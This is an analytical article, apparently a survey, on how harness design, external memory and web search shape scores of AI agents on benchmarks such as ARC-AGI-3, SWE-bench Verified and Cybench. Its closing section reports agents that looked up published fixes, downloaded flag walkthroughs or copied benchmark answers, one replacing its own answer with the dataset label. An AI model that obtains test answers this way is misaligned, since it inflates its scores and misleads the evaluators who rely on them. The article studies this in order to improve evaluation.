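| Full list, method in the prompt | Prompt | Model | Model |
| A few moves per request | Model | Model within a request, harness between requests | Model |
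| One move per tool call | Model | Tool | Model |
| Program | Model | Computer | Computer |

A correct program shows that the model can state a method that works for any number of disks, but not that it could carry out the steps itself, because the computer does that. The model may also have recalled the method, since standard solutions probably appear in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues note. To test whether the model can devise a method, a tester should change the rules so that the standard program no longer works.

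A correct list of moves shows that the model can follow a procedure accurately for a long time, but a model that gets the list wrong may still know the method. Apple's own test suggests this, because supplying the method did not help, as it probably would have if the models had not known it. Lawsen's result and Apple's are compatible, since the models could state the method but could not carry it out reliably over hundreds of moves. Much of the dispute was about which of these abilities counts as reasoning.

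Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand so that the teacher can assess their understanding. The comparison is fair for claims about working without tools, but it does not support claims about what an agent can do, since most coding agents can run a program. Someone deciding whether to use the login agent for a long, repetitive change to a repository should let it write a script, as it would in practice.

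A harness can also make long execution reliable without a program. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a Tower of Hanoi run in which the harness collected several model replies for each move and took a vote. Most of the risk in a long list of moves comes from uncaught mistakes, and voting catches many of them. One difficult move took 18 votes. The model still chose the moves, but the reliability is a property of the agent as a whole, so the run is not evidence that the model can write out a million moves unaided.

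### What two harnesses kept in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 grid games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and must discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. The score, from 0 to 100, compares the number of actions taken on each completed level with a human baseline and weights later levels more. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize holds back a semi-private set for its official scores.

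The foundation now tests models in two harnesses. The Standard harness shows the model the earlier boards and its own visible replies, and invites it to include notes for later. It discards the model's private reasoning after every action and drops the oldest turns once the history passes 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness does not invite notes. It keeps the private reasoning, in the format the model's provider uses, and replaces old turns with a summary.

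Suppose the model works out that one action rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, and it plans the next five moves. In the Standard harness, the plan carries over to the next turn only if the model writes it in its visible reply, while in the Provider Adapter the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness. With its reasoning kept and old turns summarised, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, and it recommends that testers use its own API. But ARC Prize later found a larger gap with a newer model.

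A harness can do much more than preserve what the model saw and thought. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 games, in a harness with a code interpreter, a memory system and 50 lines of strategy instructions. The instructions and the interpreter may help the model work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves, which is what the games are meant to test. Developers can also adjust a harness to public games while they build it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that eight systems scored between 5 and 38 points lower on semi-private tasks than on public ones in an earlier benchmark in the series.

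Scores should therefore not be compared across the two sets. OpenAI also reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol without naming the set. The set is probably the semi-private one, because the same post lists 0.4% for GPT-5.5, which matches the semi-private score of 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. If so, comparing 7.8% with 38.3% would mix the effect of the harness with the effect of using different games.

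### GPT-6 Astra and reasoning effort

On the semi-private games, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores for each reasoning-effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
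| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best score from each harness, and those two scores come from different effort settings. With the same setting in both harnesses, the difference is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 points at high effort.

Effort changes the Standard score by up to 45 points and the Provider Adapter score by only about 3. This may be because a model that loses its reasoning after each action has to work out the game again on every turn, and more effort helps it do so. But the Provider Adapter scores are so close to 100% that more effort could barely raise them, and effort might make a larger difference with the adapter on harder games.

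Astra's Standard score with reasoning switched off is twice its score at low effort. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, at low effort the model did a little private reasoning, which was not kept, and wrote fewer notes in its reply. ARC Prize does not report a test of this explanation.

The Provider Adapter was also cheaper, costing about \$17,300 for the test at maximum effort, compared with \$26,100 for the Standard harness. Keeping the reasoning therefore gave the model more information at each step without raising the cost.

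To find out which difference between the harnesses matters most, Lencevicius ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games and changed one component at a time. The average score was 9.2 in the Standard harness. It rose to 63.1 when the harness summarised old turns instead of dropping them, then fell to 36.3 without the invitation to take notes. With private reasoning kept as well, as in the Provider Adapter, it was 71.8.

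These results suggest that summaries and notes can replace much of the lost reasoning, but the results are fragile. Lencevicius counted one run of each combination, and he chose games where the published gap was large. On one game, two runs of the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. On the same game, he changed the limit on summary length and replaced a run that scored 71 with one that scored 18. If the earlier run counted, the average of 36.3 would be 49.7, and removing the invitation to take notes would lower the average by 13 points instead of 27.

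The Standard harness seems to have changed little between OpenAI's test and the Astra results. The version of 21 September, which Lencevicius describes, still discarded private reasoning and dropped old turns after 175,000 characters, as OpenAI had described in July. The invitation to take notes may be newer, since OpenAI mentions brief notes beside the past moves but does not say whether the harness prompted the model to write them. Until somebody compares the versions of the code, it is safer not to assume that the July and September Standard scores come from exactly the same test.

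### Which harness gives the right score

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface, identical for every provider. The harness shows the model everything it needs to solve a game and lets it decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions. OpenAI replies that it trains and deploys its models to keep their private reasoning, so results from a harness that discards this reasoning are weak evidence of how the models perform in practice.

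Each argument supports a different claim. Astra's scores in the Provider Adapter show that it can work out the rules of these games, so its lower Standard scores are not evidence that it cannot. When the claim is about that ability, the loss of reasoning is an auxiliary factor. But if the claim is that a model can decide what its later steps will need and write it down, discarding everything else is a legitimate part of the test. Astra had some success at writing such notes, developing a compact notation that recorded its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing in a few words.

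The dispute also affects how to interpret earlier failures. ARC Prize analyzed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and concluded that they often noticed what an action did but failed to turn it into a general rule. In one game, Opus discovered by its sixth step that one action rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. It may not have thought of one, or it may have formed part of one and lost it when its reasoning was discarded. Replaying the game with the reasoning kept could help show which happened. Lost reasoning probably does not fully explain such failures, since GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning.

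### Comparing models from different providers

Even when every model runs in the Standard harness, a model that plans mostly in its private reasoning loses more than one that writes its plans in the visible reply. Hu and Frank found that extra demands hurt less capable models more. Astra's results show a similar pattern across effort settings: the harness lowered its score by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. A demanding harness can therefore exaggerate the difference between two models' ability to learn a game.

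Testers should run every model in both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses and publish both scores. If a different model leads in each, testers can say that one is better at working from its own notes and the other is better with its provider's memory features. Provider Adapter scores measure the agent more than the model, so testers should never compare a score from one provider's adapter with a competitor's Standard score.

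The limits also need to match. OpenAI's test allowed 175,000 tokens where the official harness allowed 175,000 characters. OpenAI says the two limits were close because most of the text is grids, in which its system counts each character as one token. Another provider's system may split the same grid into more tokens, so the same token limit may hold fewer grids. A tester can avoid this problem by setting the limit in grids or characters and reporting the money and time each model used. The games and effort settings should match too, although "high" may mean different amounts of reasoning at different companies.

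Some aids, such as summaries the model writes, mostly preserve what it has already seen or worked out. Others add something new, as when a code interpreter searches thousands of positions or written instructions supply a strategy. Testers who want to measure learning should allow the aids that preserve information and test the others separately. Otherwise, a provider with better instructions may appear to have a model that learns faster.

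### Comparing models with people

Test conditions for people and models often differ in ways that researchers overlook. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which Lakretz and colleagues tested whether people and language models could match subjects to verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. People did better. In a 2023 case study, Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When he added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples removed a difference between the conditions, although they may not have conveyed exactly as much as the human training did.

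ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem because neither people nor models receive instructions. About 500 members of the public took the human tests, and ARC Prize notes that they had no scratchpad or code interpreter. It therefore treats Astra's results in PRO-LONG, a harness in which the model wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs, as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

That reasoning is sound for the code interpreter but does not settle how much memory a model should have. People without paper can still remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The human equivalent of the Standard harness would be a relay in which a new player makes each move after seeing the recorded boards and the previous players' notes. No human tester played that way. However, people cannot recall hundreds of boards exactly, as a model with a long context window can. The Provider Adapter seems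 closer to the human condition because it lets the model continue its own line of thought, but it also gives the model a more exact record than any person has.

No harness will match human memory exactly, so a tester should also vary the human conditions, for example by having some participants play from memory and others with paper. If paper hardly changes their results, a model's written notes are unlikely to give it an unfair advantage on these games. If paper helps a lot, the tester should compare a note-taking model with the people who had paper.

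Comparisons between people and models also need to account for other differences in conditions. People see a picture of the game, while models receive the board as text. Participants attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or roughly ten minutes per game, whereas the benchmark allows a model's run to last up to 12 hours. A model that uses fewer actions than people may therefore have spent far more time choosing each one.

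The tester also has to say which people the model is being compared with. ARC Prize states that humans can solve every game; according to its earlier analysis, this means that at least two people without special training solved each one. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who failed. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, but this compares it only with people who solved the level. To compare Astra with a typical person, the tester would also have to count failed human attempts.

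## Memory between sessions: storing, finding and using notes

If an agent repairs the login bug on Monday and starts a new session on Friday, anything it should still know from Monday has to come from its external memory. Preserving the model's reasoning within one game does not help here. Suppose the agent learned on Monday that the project's tests need a running database. It has to write this down and maintain the store, deleting the note if the project later stops using the database. When the tests fail on Friday, it has to retrieve the note and use it properly, by starting the database but not assuming that the database caused every later failure.

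### How one score hides four steps

In an invented test, each task depends on one fact from an earlier session. For 90% of the tasks, the agent's store contains a correct and current note, which covers both writing and maintaining. The agent finds 80% of those notes and properly uses 75% of the ones it finds. If it never succeeds without the note, its score is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.54.$$

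An agent that stores 60% of the facts, finds 90% of its notes and correctly uses all the notes it finds also scores 0.54. Its developers should work on getting it to store more of the facts. For the original agent, perfect storage would raise the score only to 0.60, while perfect use would raise it to 0.72.

A tester can find where the agent loses points by replacing one part at a time. With an empty store, the agent may still complete some tasks by luck or from general knowledge. If it scores 0.30 that way, the notes account for only 0.24 of the 0.54. If it scores higher with an empty store than with a full one, the notes are lowering its score.

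The tester can then stand in for a perfect retriever by picking the right note from the agent's own store and placing it in the context. In the example, the score rises to 0.675, so poor retrieval had lowered it by 0.135. If the tester also supplies the facts the agent never stored, the score rises to 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 is due to misuse. This assumes the agent uses supplied notes just as well as notes it finds itself. The assumption fails if the tasks with hard-to-find notes are also harder in other ways.

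*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 3,065 simulated conversation histories of about 17 sessions each. When the researchers supplied the correct notes, the models answered between 78.7% and 96.3% of the questions correctly. When the models had to build and search their own stores of notes, the 16 open-weight models averaged 47.7% and the four proprietary models averaged 57.4%. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore seems to occur while the model is storing and finding notes, before it uses them, although Tao and colleagues warn that the gap does not establish how much of the loss each step causes.

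They also scored each step separately. Unlike in the invented example, multiplying these scores does not give the overall result. Kimi-K3 had the best overall result, 74.9%, but it wrote down only 18.6% of the notes in the answer key. When searching a correct store, it ranked 62.1% of the needed notes high enough to count, and when given the notes, it answered with 95.0% accuracy. Multiplying these three figures would predict an overall score of 11%. Perhaps the questions mostly concern facts that models tend to record, or the scoring gives too little credit to notes that are worded or divided differently from the key.

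The separate scores are still useful for diagnosis. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded more of the key than any other model, 24.3%, but answered only 42.4% of the questions correctly because it declined to answer 42.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 13.4% of the key and answered 70.4% of the questions correctly. Someone who saw only Gemini's final score might have tried to fix its note-taking, which was the best of the 20 models. A quarter of GPT-OSS-120B's correct answers had no support in the notes it retrieved. Testing it with an empty store would show how many of those answers it could have given without memory.

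All the models maintained the store poorly. The best one scored 41 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken deletions, even though it started with a correct store and a correct list of the session's new facts.

### From recalling conversations to making decisions

LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two benchmarks from 2024, established the usual test of memory, in which an agent answers questions about a long history of conversations. A typical question might be which city the user moved to last spring, which takes little further work to answer once the agent has found the right passage.

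In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked whether errors on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and two newer benchmarks reflected a failure to retrieve enough evidence for the correct answer. Depending on the benchmark, the system missed the evidence and answered wrongly on 47.4% to 66.1% of all questions. It found the evidence and still answered wrongly on only 5.8% to 13.7%. LoCoMo and LongMemEval, both from 2024, remain in wide use, and a second version of LongMemEval now covers knowledge of how to carry out tasks. But scores on the original tests mainly measure search through past conversations and are weak evidence that an agent will make good decisions with what it finds.

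Xiang and colleagues built their own benchmark around those decisions. Each of its five task types requires the agent to do something different with a memory: disregard it when answering a factual question, keep it within its proper scope, let verified evidence override it, choose the newer of two versions, or use it to personalise an answer. They tested seven memory systems, each with two models. When three of the systems used the small model Qwen3-8B, 61% to 62% of their errors occurred after they had retrieved the relevant memory. The results differ from those on the older benchmarks largely because of the choice of tasks, so neither result shows where agents in general go wrong.

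The tasks with two versions of a preference show that failing to remove old notes can lead a model to use the wrong one. Qwen3-8B chose correctly 53% of the time when the memory system Mem0 returned only the new version, but 26% of the time when it returned both. With another system, A-Mem, which returned both versions in nearly every case, the model was right 24% of the time. Deleting the old version would remove a choice that the model often gets wrong, although the cases where Mem0 returned only the new version may also have been easier.

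How much maintenance a memory store needs seems to depend on the model. With the entire dialogue in context and nothing deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 77.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek's figure fell to 56.9% with Mem0, possibly because breaking the conversation into separate notes removed clues about which preference came later.

### What the Library Theorem proves

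*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) calculates how much harder retrieval gets as the store grows. The theorem treats the context window as a page, a block of text of limited length. The store has $N$ pages, and the model reads one page per step. In an unindexed store, the model knows nothing about a page before reading it. An indexed store has additional pages that list where the keys are. Each index page points to $b$ others, and the model follows the pointers to the page it needs.

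If the needed page is equally likely to be anywhere in an unindexed store, the average number of reads is

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+N}{N} = \frac{N+1}{2},$$

and in the worst case the model reads all $N$ pages. In an indexed store, every index page narrows the search by a factor of $b$, so the model needs at most $\lceil \log_b N \rceil + 1$ reads. With 1,000 pages and $b = 10$, that is 4 reads compared with an average of about 500. If the agent adds a page and searches the store at each of $T$ steps, the total cost grows roughly with $T^2$ without an index and with $T\log T$ with one.

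The proof assumes that a correct index exists, that the agent knows which key to look for, and that it follows the pointers without mistakes. It covers only the work of retrieving a note, so an agent can find a false or irrelevant note as quickly as a useful one. The comparison also leaves out the common case of a coding agent running a text search over its notes files, where the computer reads every page but the model receives only the matching lines. The theorem is a good reason not to make a model read through its notes page by page, but it does not favour any particular memory product.

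Mainen tested the prediction by having GPT-4o-mini look up four-letter codes on pages of ten entries. With 500 entries, the model read a median of 21 pages when they were in random order and one when it had an index. Accuracy was 94% in both conditions, but the index reduced token use from about 25,000 to 1,800.

Sorting the pages without an index did not help GPT-4o-mini at this size. The newer GPT-5.4 could search the sorted pages by repeatedly halving the range, and it found the entry in a median of five reads. With an index, it needed about two calls, one to open the index and one to read the page. A better model can therefore partly make up for the lack of an index, at least in a small store.

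GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell unexpectedly to 27% when it had to look up familiar encyclopedia facts in a store with 200 entries and a two-level index. Of 30 attempts, 22 reached the limit of 100,000 tokens, and most never opened a page of facts. Mainen concludes that the model generated answers from what it had learned in training instead of looking them up, and recommends having models build indexes and ordinary software follow them. But accuracy on the same kind of entries was 100% with a single-level index, so familiarity alone cannot explain the failure. The evidence also comes from only one, fairly old model.

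### Working from a notebook

If an agent's notes are short, a harness can avoid the retrieval problem by loading all of them at every step. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulation where an agent manages a football club for 20 in-game years. The agent buys players, negotiates contracts, builds facilities and answers to a board that can dismiss it. The simulation pauses for decisions roughly 340 to 400 times, and each pause starts a new conversation. The harness supplies the current state of the club and the last ten actions, and the agent can look up past results. But only its notebook carries its plans and the reasons for them from one pause to the next. The game's rules determine the score, with no human or model judge.

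This design tests whether an agent can use its notes to follow a long-term plan, which questions about past conversations don't test. A youth academy takes years to bring any benefit, so the agent has to write down why it is paying for one, keep the plan up to date, and still act on it many conversations later. Every model also follows the same rule for what carries over between conversations.

Fifteen models each managed a club in three simulated worlds against scripted opponents. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average score, 90.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest, 36.9. A script that could see the players' hidden abilities scored 95.5.

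Wang, Gao and colleagues scored how similar each notebook was from one season to the next, from 0 for a complete rewrite to 1 for identical text. They describe two ways a notebook can fail. GPT-5.6 Sol (0.91) mostly added text, so old entries made the current ones hard to find. Claude Sonnet 5 (0.20) and Qwen3.7-Max (0.23) rewrote so much that no plan lasted. Fable 5 was in between (0.39).

The scores only partly support this account. GPT-5.6 Sol finished fourth, with 86.4, although its notebook had grown too long, and Haiku 4.5 finished last even though its similarity of 0.31 was the median. A notebook can also change by the right amount and still contain the wrong information. Repeating some runs with a blank notebook at every pause would show more directly how much the notes contribute.

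The football simulation forces a fresh start, whereas checkpoint-and-purge methods let the agent decide when to reset its context, after saving its plan and the facts it has confirmed. *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, CORAL, which gives the agent two tools for this. On the first 150 questions of BrowseComp, a benchmark of long web searches, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 46 correctly (30.7%) with the tools and 34 (22.7%) in a ReAct loop with the same search functions.

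The largest reported gain is harder to attribute to memory. On GAIA, Qwen3-8B scored 19.4% in a ReAct loop and 20.4% when told to use the CORAL tools. It scored 42.8% after training on examples of their use and then reinforcement learning, but the training also taught it to search and call tools correctly. The trained agent used 136,000 input tokens per attempt, compared with 1,078,000 for the ReAct loop. It cleared its context only about once in every five attempts, so most of the saving seems to come from making a third as many model calls, perhaps because an agent that has written down its findings does not search for them again.

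Purging also removes history that an agent may need to repair an earlier mistake, as Zhu, Liang and colleagues note. Suppose the login agent saves "the length check works" as a confirmed fact and clears the test output that supported it. If the note is wrong, the agent has lost the easiest way to find out.

### Giving each note the right weight

In another version of the football simulation, where the models managed rival clubs in the same league, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players. In year 19 it wrote again that it should spend its reserves on young players, but it finished with about 2,100 million credits unspent. The note was correct and the harness had loaded it at every pause, so neither writing nor retrieval can explain the failure.

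Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCALIB*, measure this last step by itself. They give a model a request together with a set of notes, and specify how much each statement in the notes should affect the answer. For the login bug, a note naming the file that checks passwords should control where the agent makes its edit. A note that the owner likes short commit messages should affect only the commit message, and a note about the colour of the logo should have no effect. The three levels count as 2, 1 and 0. A judge model estimates the level at which the answer actually used each statement. If $O$ is the total excess and $U$ the total shortfall, the answer's score is

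$$0.5^{\,O+U}.$$

An agent that fixed the right file but wrote a long commit message that mentioned the logo would have $O = 1$ and $U = 1$, for a score of 0.25.

The test set has 1,500 examples from health, coding and general assistance. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the nine models, but only 28.4% of its answers gave every statement exactly the right weight. It overused at least one statement in 53.3% of its answers and underused at least one in 35.8%. All the other models except Qwen3-8B also overused statements more often than they underused them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B overused them most often, in 80.2% of its answers.

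The 28.4% may be less bad than it sounds, because a model that handled each of ten independent statements correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right in only 35% of cases. The models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have lowered their performance. The judge seems reliable, since its judgments matched a human annotator's in 96.7% of 150 sampled cases.

When Cao and colleagues trained models on these tasks with standard methods, one kind of error became rarer and the other more common, as if the models had learned how much to rely on notes in general instead of when to rely on a particular note. Their own training method, which assigns separate credit for the two kinds of error, balanced them better.

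### When the notes are wrong

People can also trust their notes too much, as Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) showed in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*. Students heard a list of about 20 words and typed them into a computer file. The screen then went dark for 30 seconds while they counted backwards by sevens. When the file came back, they wrote down the words they had heard and rated their confidence in each. The file was accurate for three rounds. In the fourth, the researcher secretly added a word while the screen was dark.

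In the first experiment, all 72 participants wrote down the added word, but not all of them believed it had been on the original list. When the word was in the middle of the list, their average confidence that it was original was 79%, not far below the 89% for genuine words. When it came first, the average was 46%, and 17 of the 36 participants had zero confidence in it. Counting only the words participants wrote down would have exaggerated how many were deceived. Across three experiments, participants rarely noticed the change, and the added word often became a false memory.

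Risko and colleagues suggest several causes. People who expect to have the file may not memorise the words well, so they have little to compare the file with. They also expect to have forgotten some words, so an unfamiliar one does not make them suspicious, and they generally trust computer files. Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, provide some support for the memory explanation. Participants who expected to have their lists, but had to recall the words without them, remembered fewer of the real words and recalled more words that had not appeared.

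In *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) varied what people expected to test why they accept words added to their files. Some participants learned that the researchers had already altered their file once. Others heard before typing that they would not have the file later. Both warnings made people less likely to accept an added word.

Models also follow wrong notes. In the factual questions of *MemSyco-Bench*, the user has earlier expressed a belief or preference that points to a wrong answer. The results include tests with an empty memory store and tests in which the model is given the whole dialogue, so retrieval cannot fail. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

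| Memory | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 74.3 |
| Whole dialogue | 30.6 | 61.7 |
| Seven memory systems | 26.0 to 36.0 | 56.3 to 63.4 |

Both models did best with no memory at all, so better retrieval would not solve the problem.

Mainen also shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages. With 500 entries, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 58% with the shuffled index and 94% with no index. The model could have noticed the error, because the page it opened did not contain the key. It usually then searched other pages, but often failed to find the answer.

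Weak memory of the original words best fits the human results, but it cannot be the cause for an agent in a new session, which has no memory at all of what it wrote on Monday because its weights have not changed and its context is empty. If someone edits the notes on Wednesday, the agent can detect this only by checking them against something else, such as the repository or a protected log. On the factual questions, however, the models could often answer correctly without memory, so they had relevant knowledge but gave the note too much weight.

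Trust in the store might be a shared cause, but only in the sense that both people and models treat notes as accurate by default. The effects of warnings are some evidence about this. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. When the model had the whole dialogue in context, this warning raised its score by 31.6 points on tasks where a memory conflicted with evidence. But in every condition tested, the model did 13 to 21 points worse at using valid preferences. The warning seems to have made the model rely less on memory in general, without making it much better at telling good notes from bad ones. Asking "Are you sure?" after an answer lowered average performance by 10 to 28 points in all four conditions.

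A closer copy of the word-list experiment could separate the causes. The agent would write a list to a file, and the tester would add an item before the agent reads the file back. In half the runs, the harness would also clear the original list from the context before that reading. If the agent rejects the added item only when it can see the original, its problem is a missing record, and a protected copy should help. If it accepts the item even when it can see the original, it trusts the file too much. The tester should also count how often the agent acts on the item, as in the test based on Twin Otto, because copying it into an answer is weaker evidence of trust.

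### Resets, task order and repeated sequences

If the login agent keeps its notes file through a benchmark of 50 repairs, its result on the twentieth depends on what it wrote during the first nineteen. One good early note may help with many later tasks, and one false note may spoil them. The results then tend to rise and fall together, so 50 tasks provide less evidence than they seem to. If the results of any two tasks have a correlation of $r$ when the tester repeats the sequence, $n$ tasks are worth about

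$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With 50 tasks and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about 8.5.

The simplest remedy is to reset the store to the same state before every task. That state can be empty or can include existing notes, such as six months' worth. The reset has to cover every place where the agent can leave information, including databases, temporary files and unfinished branches of the repository.

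If the memory store is reset after every task, the tester cannot see whether the agent improves with experience. To measure that, the tester has to keep the store and run the tasks in sequence, which makes their order matter. If the last ten repairs happen to be easy, the agent will appear to have learned even if it has not. Risko and colleagues faced a similar problem with their word lists and rotated them so that each list appeared equally often in each round.

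For four tasks, simple rotation gives the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Every task appears once in each position, but B comes straight after A in three of the four orders. If the notes from A contain a useful hint for B, B will look easier than it is. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB avoid this, because each task also comes directly after every other task exactly once. Effects that last longer than one task can remain.

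The tester also needs to run several complete sequences of tasks, because each sequence gives only one observation of how the store develops. The tester can let the agent keep its notes in half of the sequences and reset the store before every task in the other half, using the same task orders and starting notes for both. The average difference in performance between the halves on later tasks estimates how much the accumulated notes contribute. Both halves have the same notes on the first task, so any difference there must be due to chance or a fault in the set-up.

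Long sequences are expensive, so testers tend to run only a few. In the football simulation, Fable 5 led Kimi K2.6 by 2.5 points on average, but Fable 5's scores had a spread of 5.2 points across its three worlds. Three sequences are too few to say with confidence which model manages better, even though each contained hundreds of decisions. The ranking also depended on sequence length. In one world, the order of the models after five years correlated only 0.19 with the final order, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which led after both five and ten years, finished twelfth.

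## Search: looking up knowledge and looking up the answer

A web search can return anything people have published, including the answer to the test item, whereas a notes file contains only what the agent or its developers put there. Many benchmarks are public so that others can repeat the test, and coding benchmarks often reuse bugs that programmers fixed years ago. An agent that finds the answer online can score full marks without having the ability the tester wanted to measure.

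### Background, method and answer

Suppose the login bug comes from an open-source project whose programmers have since fixed it. Documentation on how the password library treats an empty string is background knowledge. A tutorial that recommends rejecting empty input before comparing passwords describes a method. The programmers' fix to the login function is the answer.

One search can return both useful knowledge and the answer. When an agent is asked to fix a bug in a package, installing the newest version, a routine step in programming, can also give it the repaired code. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that OpenAI's o3 installed later versions of the software it was supposed to fix and read the source code. In one transcript, o3 wrote that it would download the published change from GitHub for "a lesson", which suggests learning a method, but the page contained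 the answer.

Looking up knowledge is harder to distinguish from looking up the answer in a security task. Cybench consists of challenges from hacking competitions, in which the player breaks into a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. Competitors often post walkthroughs afterwards, which teach a method for breaking into that particular program and may include the flag. An agent that follows the steps still has to carry out the attack. In one run, GPT-5 skipped the attack by downloading a walkthrough, searching it for text in the flag's format and submitting the match.

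CAISI uses the term solution contamination for cases where an agent solves a task using information that the tester didn't intend it to have and that the real setting wouldn't offer. Looking up the fix in the login task is contamination, because a programmer with a new bug can't look up its future fix. For a security task, whether a walkthrough counts as contamination depends on the ability being claimed. A walkthrough spoils a test of whether an agent can discover an unknown flaw. But someone attacking a known flaw would read what others had published about it, so a test of that ability would underestimate the agent if it blocked those pages. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) similarly counts earlier access to information as contamination only if it lets the system reach the score without the claimed capability.

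To tell whether an agent looked up knowledge or the answer, a tester can ask whether the page it found would exist if the task were new. Documentation and tutorials would still exist, but not a fix or walkthrough written for that task.

### How often agents find the answer

CAISI searched its old evaluation logs with an AI tool and had people check the successful cases. On Cybench, GPT-5 found an answer online three times and o3 once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 succeeded by reading later code on 2 of 498 tasks, and none of the other four models did so. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports such successes in 0.3% of Cybench logs and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs. Both figures are lower bounds because the tool can miss cases.

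By contrast, in the early runs of *What Does a Harness Buy?*, also on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%). In 152 of these, the agent cited the number of the task's own bug report or proposed change, so it was not merely browsing similar problems. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts.

Liu and Han's figures differ from CAISI's partly because they counted every fetch, while CAISI counted successes that depended on the lookup. The models also differed. An open-web comparison between DeepSeek and Claude would have favoured DeepSeek, which looked up fixes that Claude rarely sought. Of the attempts that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. This 25-point gap may overstate the benefit of fetching, since fixes might be easier to find for easier bugs.

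Angulo and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify a benchmark as free of this problem, because it arises in individual runs. The same tasks can be safe with one model and network setting and useless with another. They propose publishing each score with a disclosure form where "unknown" is an allowed entry.

Search agents can also find copies of question-and-answer benchmarks online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports that three Perplexity search agents retrieved copies of test questions from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, each agent did this for about 3.4% of questions. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions across their benchmarks fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, retrieving the copies added only about half a point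 to a total score on Humanity's Last Exam, which matters mainly when leading models' scores are very close.

Some of these agents recognised the test. Han and colleagues quote logs in which an agent wrote that it had found the dataset. In one case, the agent replaced its own answer with the dataset's label.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond Hugging Face and separated three grades of leakage in searches on six medical benchmarks: an address that points to a benchmark or exam site, a page with the question or its source but no answer, and a page with both the question and the answer. The main agent tested, Tongyi Deep Research, got an address pointing to a benchmark or exam site for about a third of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. This is weak evidence of recognition, because the search engine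 determines which addresses are returned.

On the benchmark MedMCQA, Tongyi opened a page containing the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions and got about 95% of those right. How much this raised its total score depends on how many of them it would have got right without those pages. The leaks added about 1 point if it would have got 90% right, as it did on questions with no suspicious web addresses, or about 5 points if it would have got 72%, its score without search.

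Wang and colleagues report that scores on questions from Humanity's Last Exam were inflated by up to 4%, which matches the gap between Tongyi's overall score, 24.8%, and its 20.8% on questions with no suspicious addresses. But the agent found leaked answers to only 3 of the 149 questions, so they can have added at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty between questions with and without suspicious addresses.

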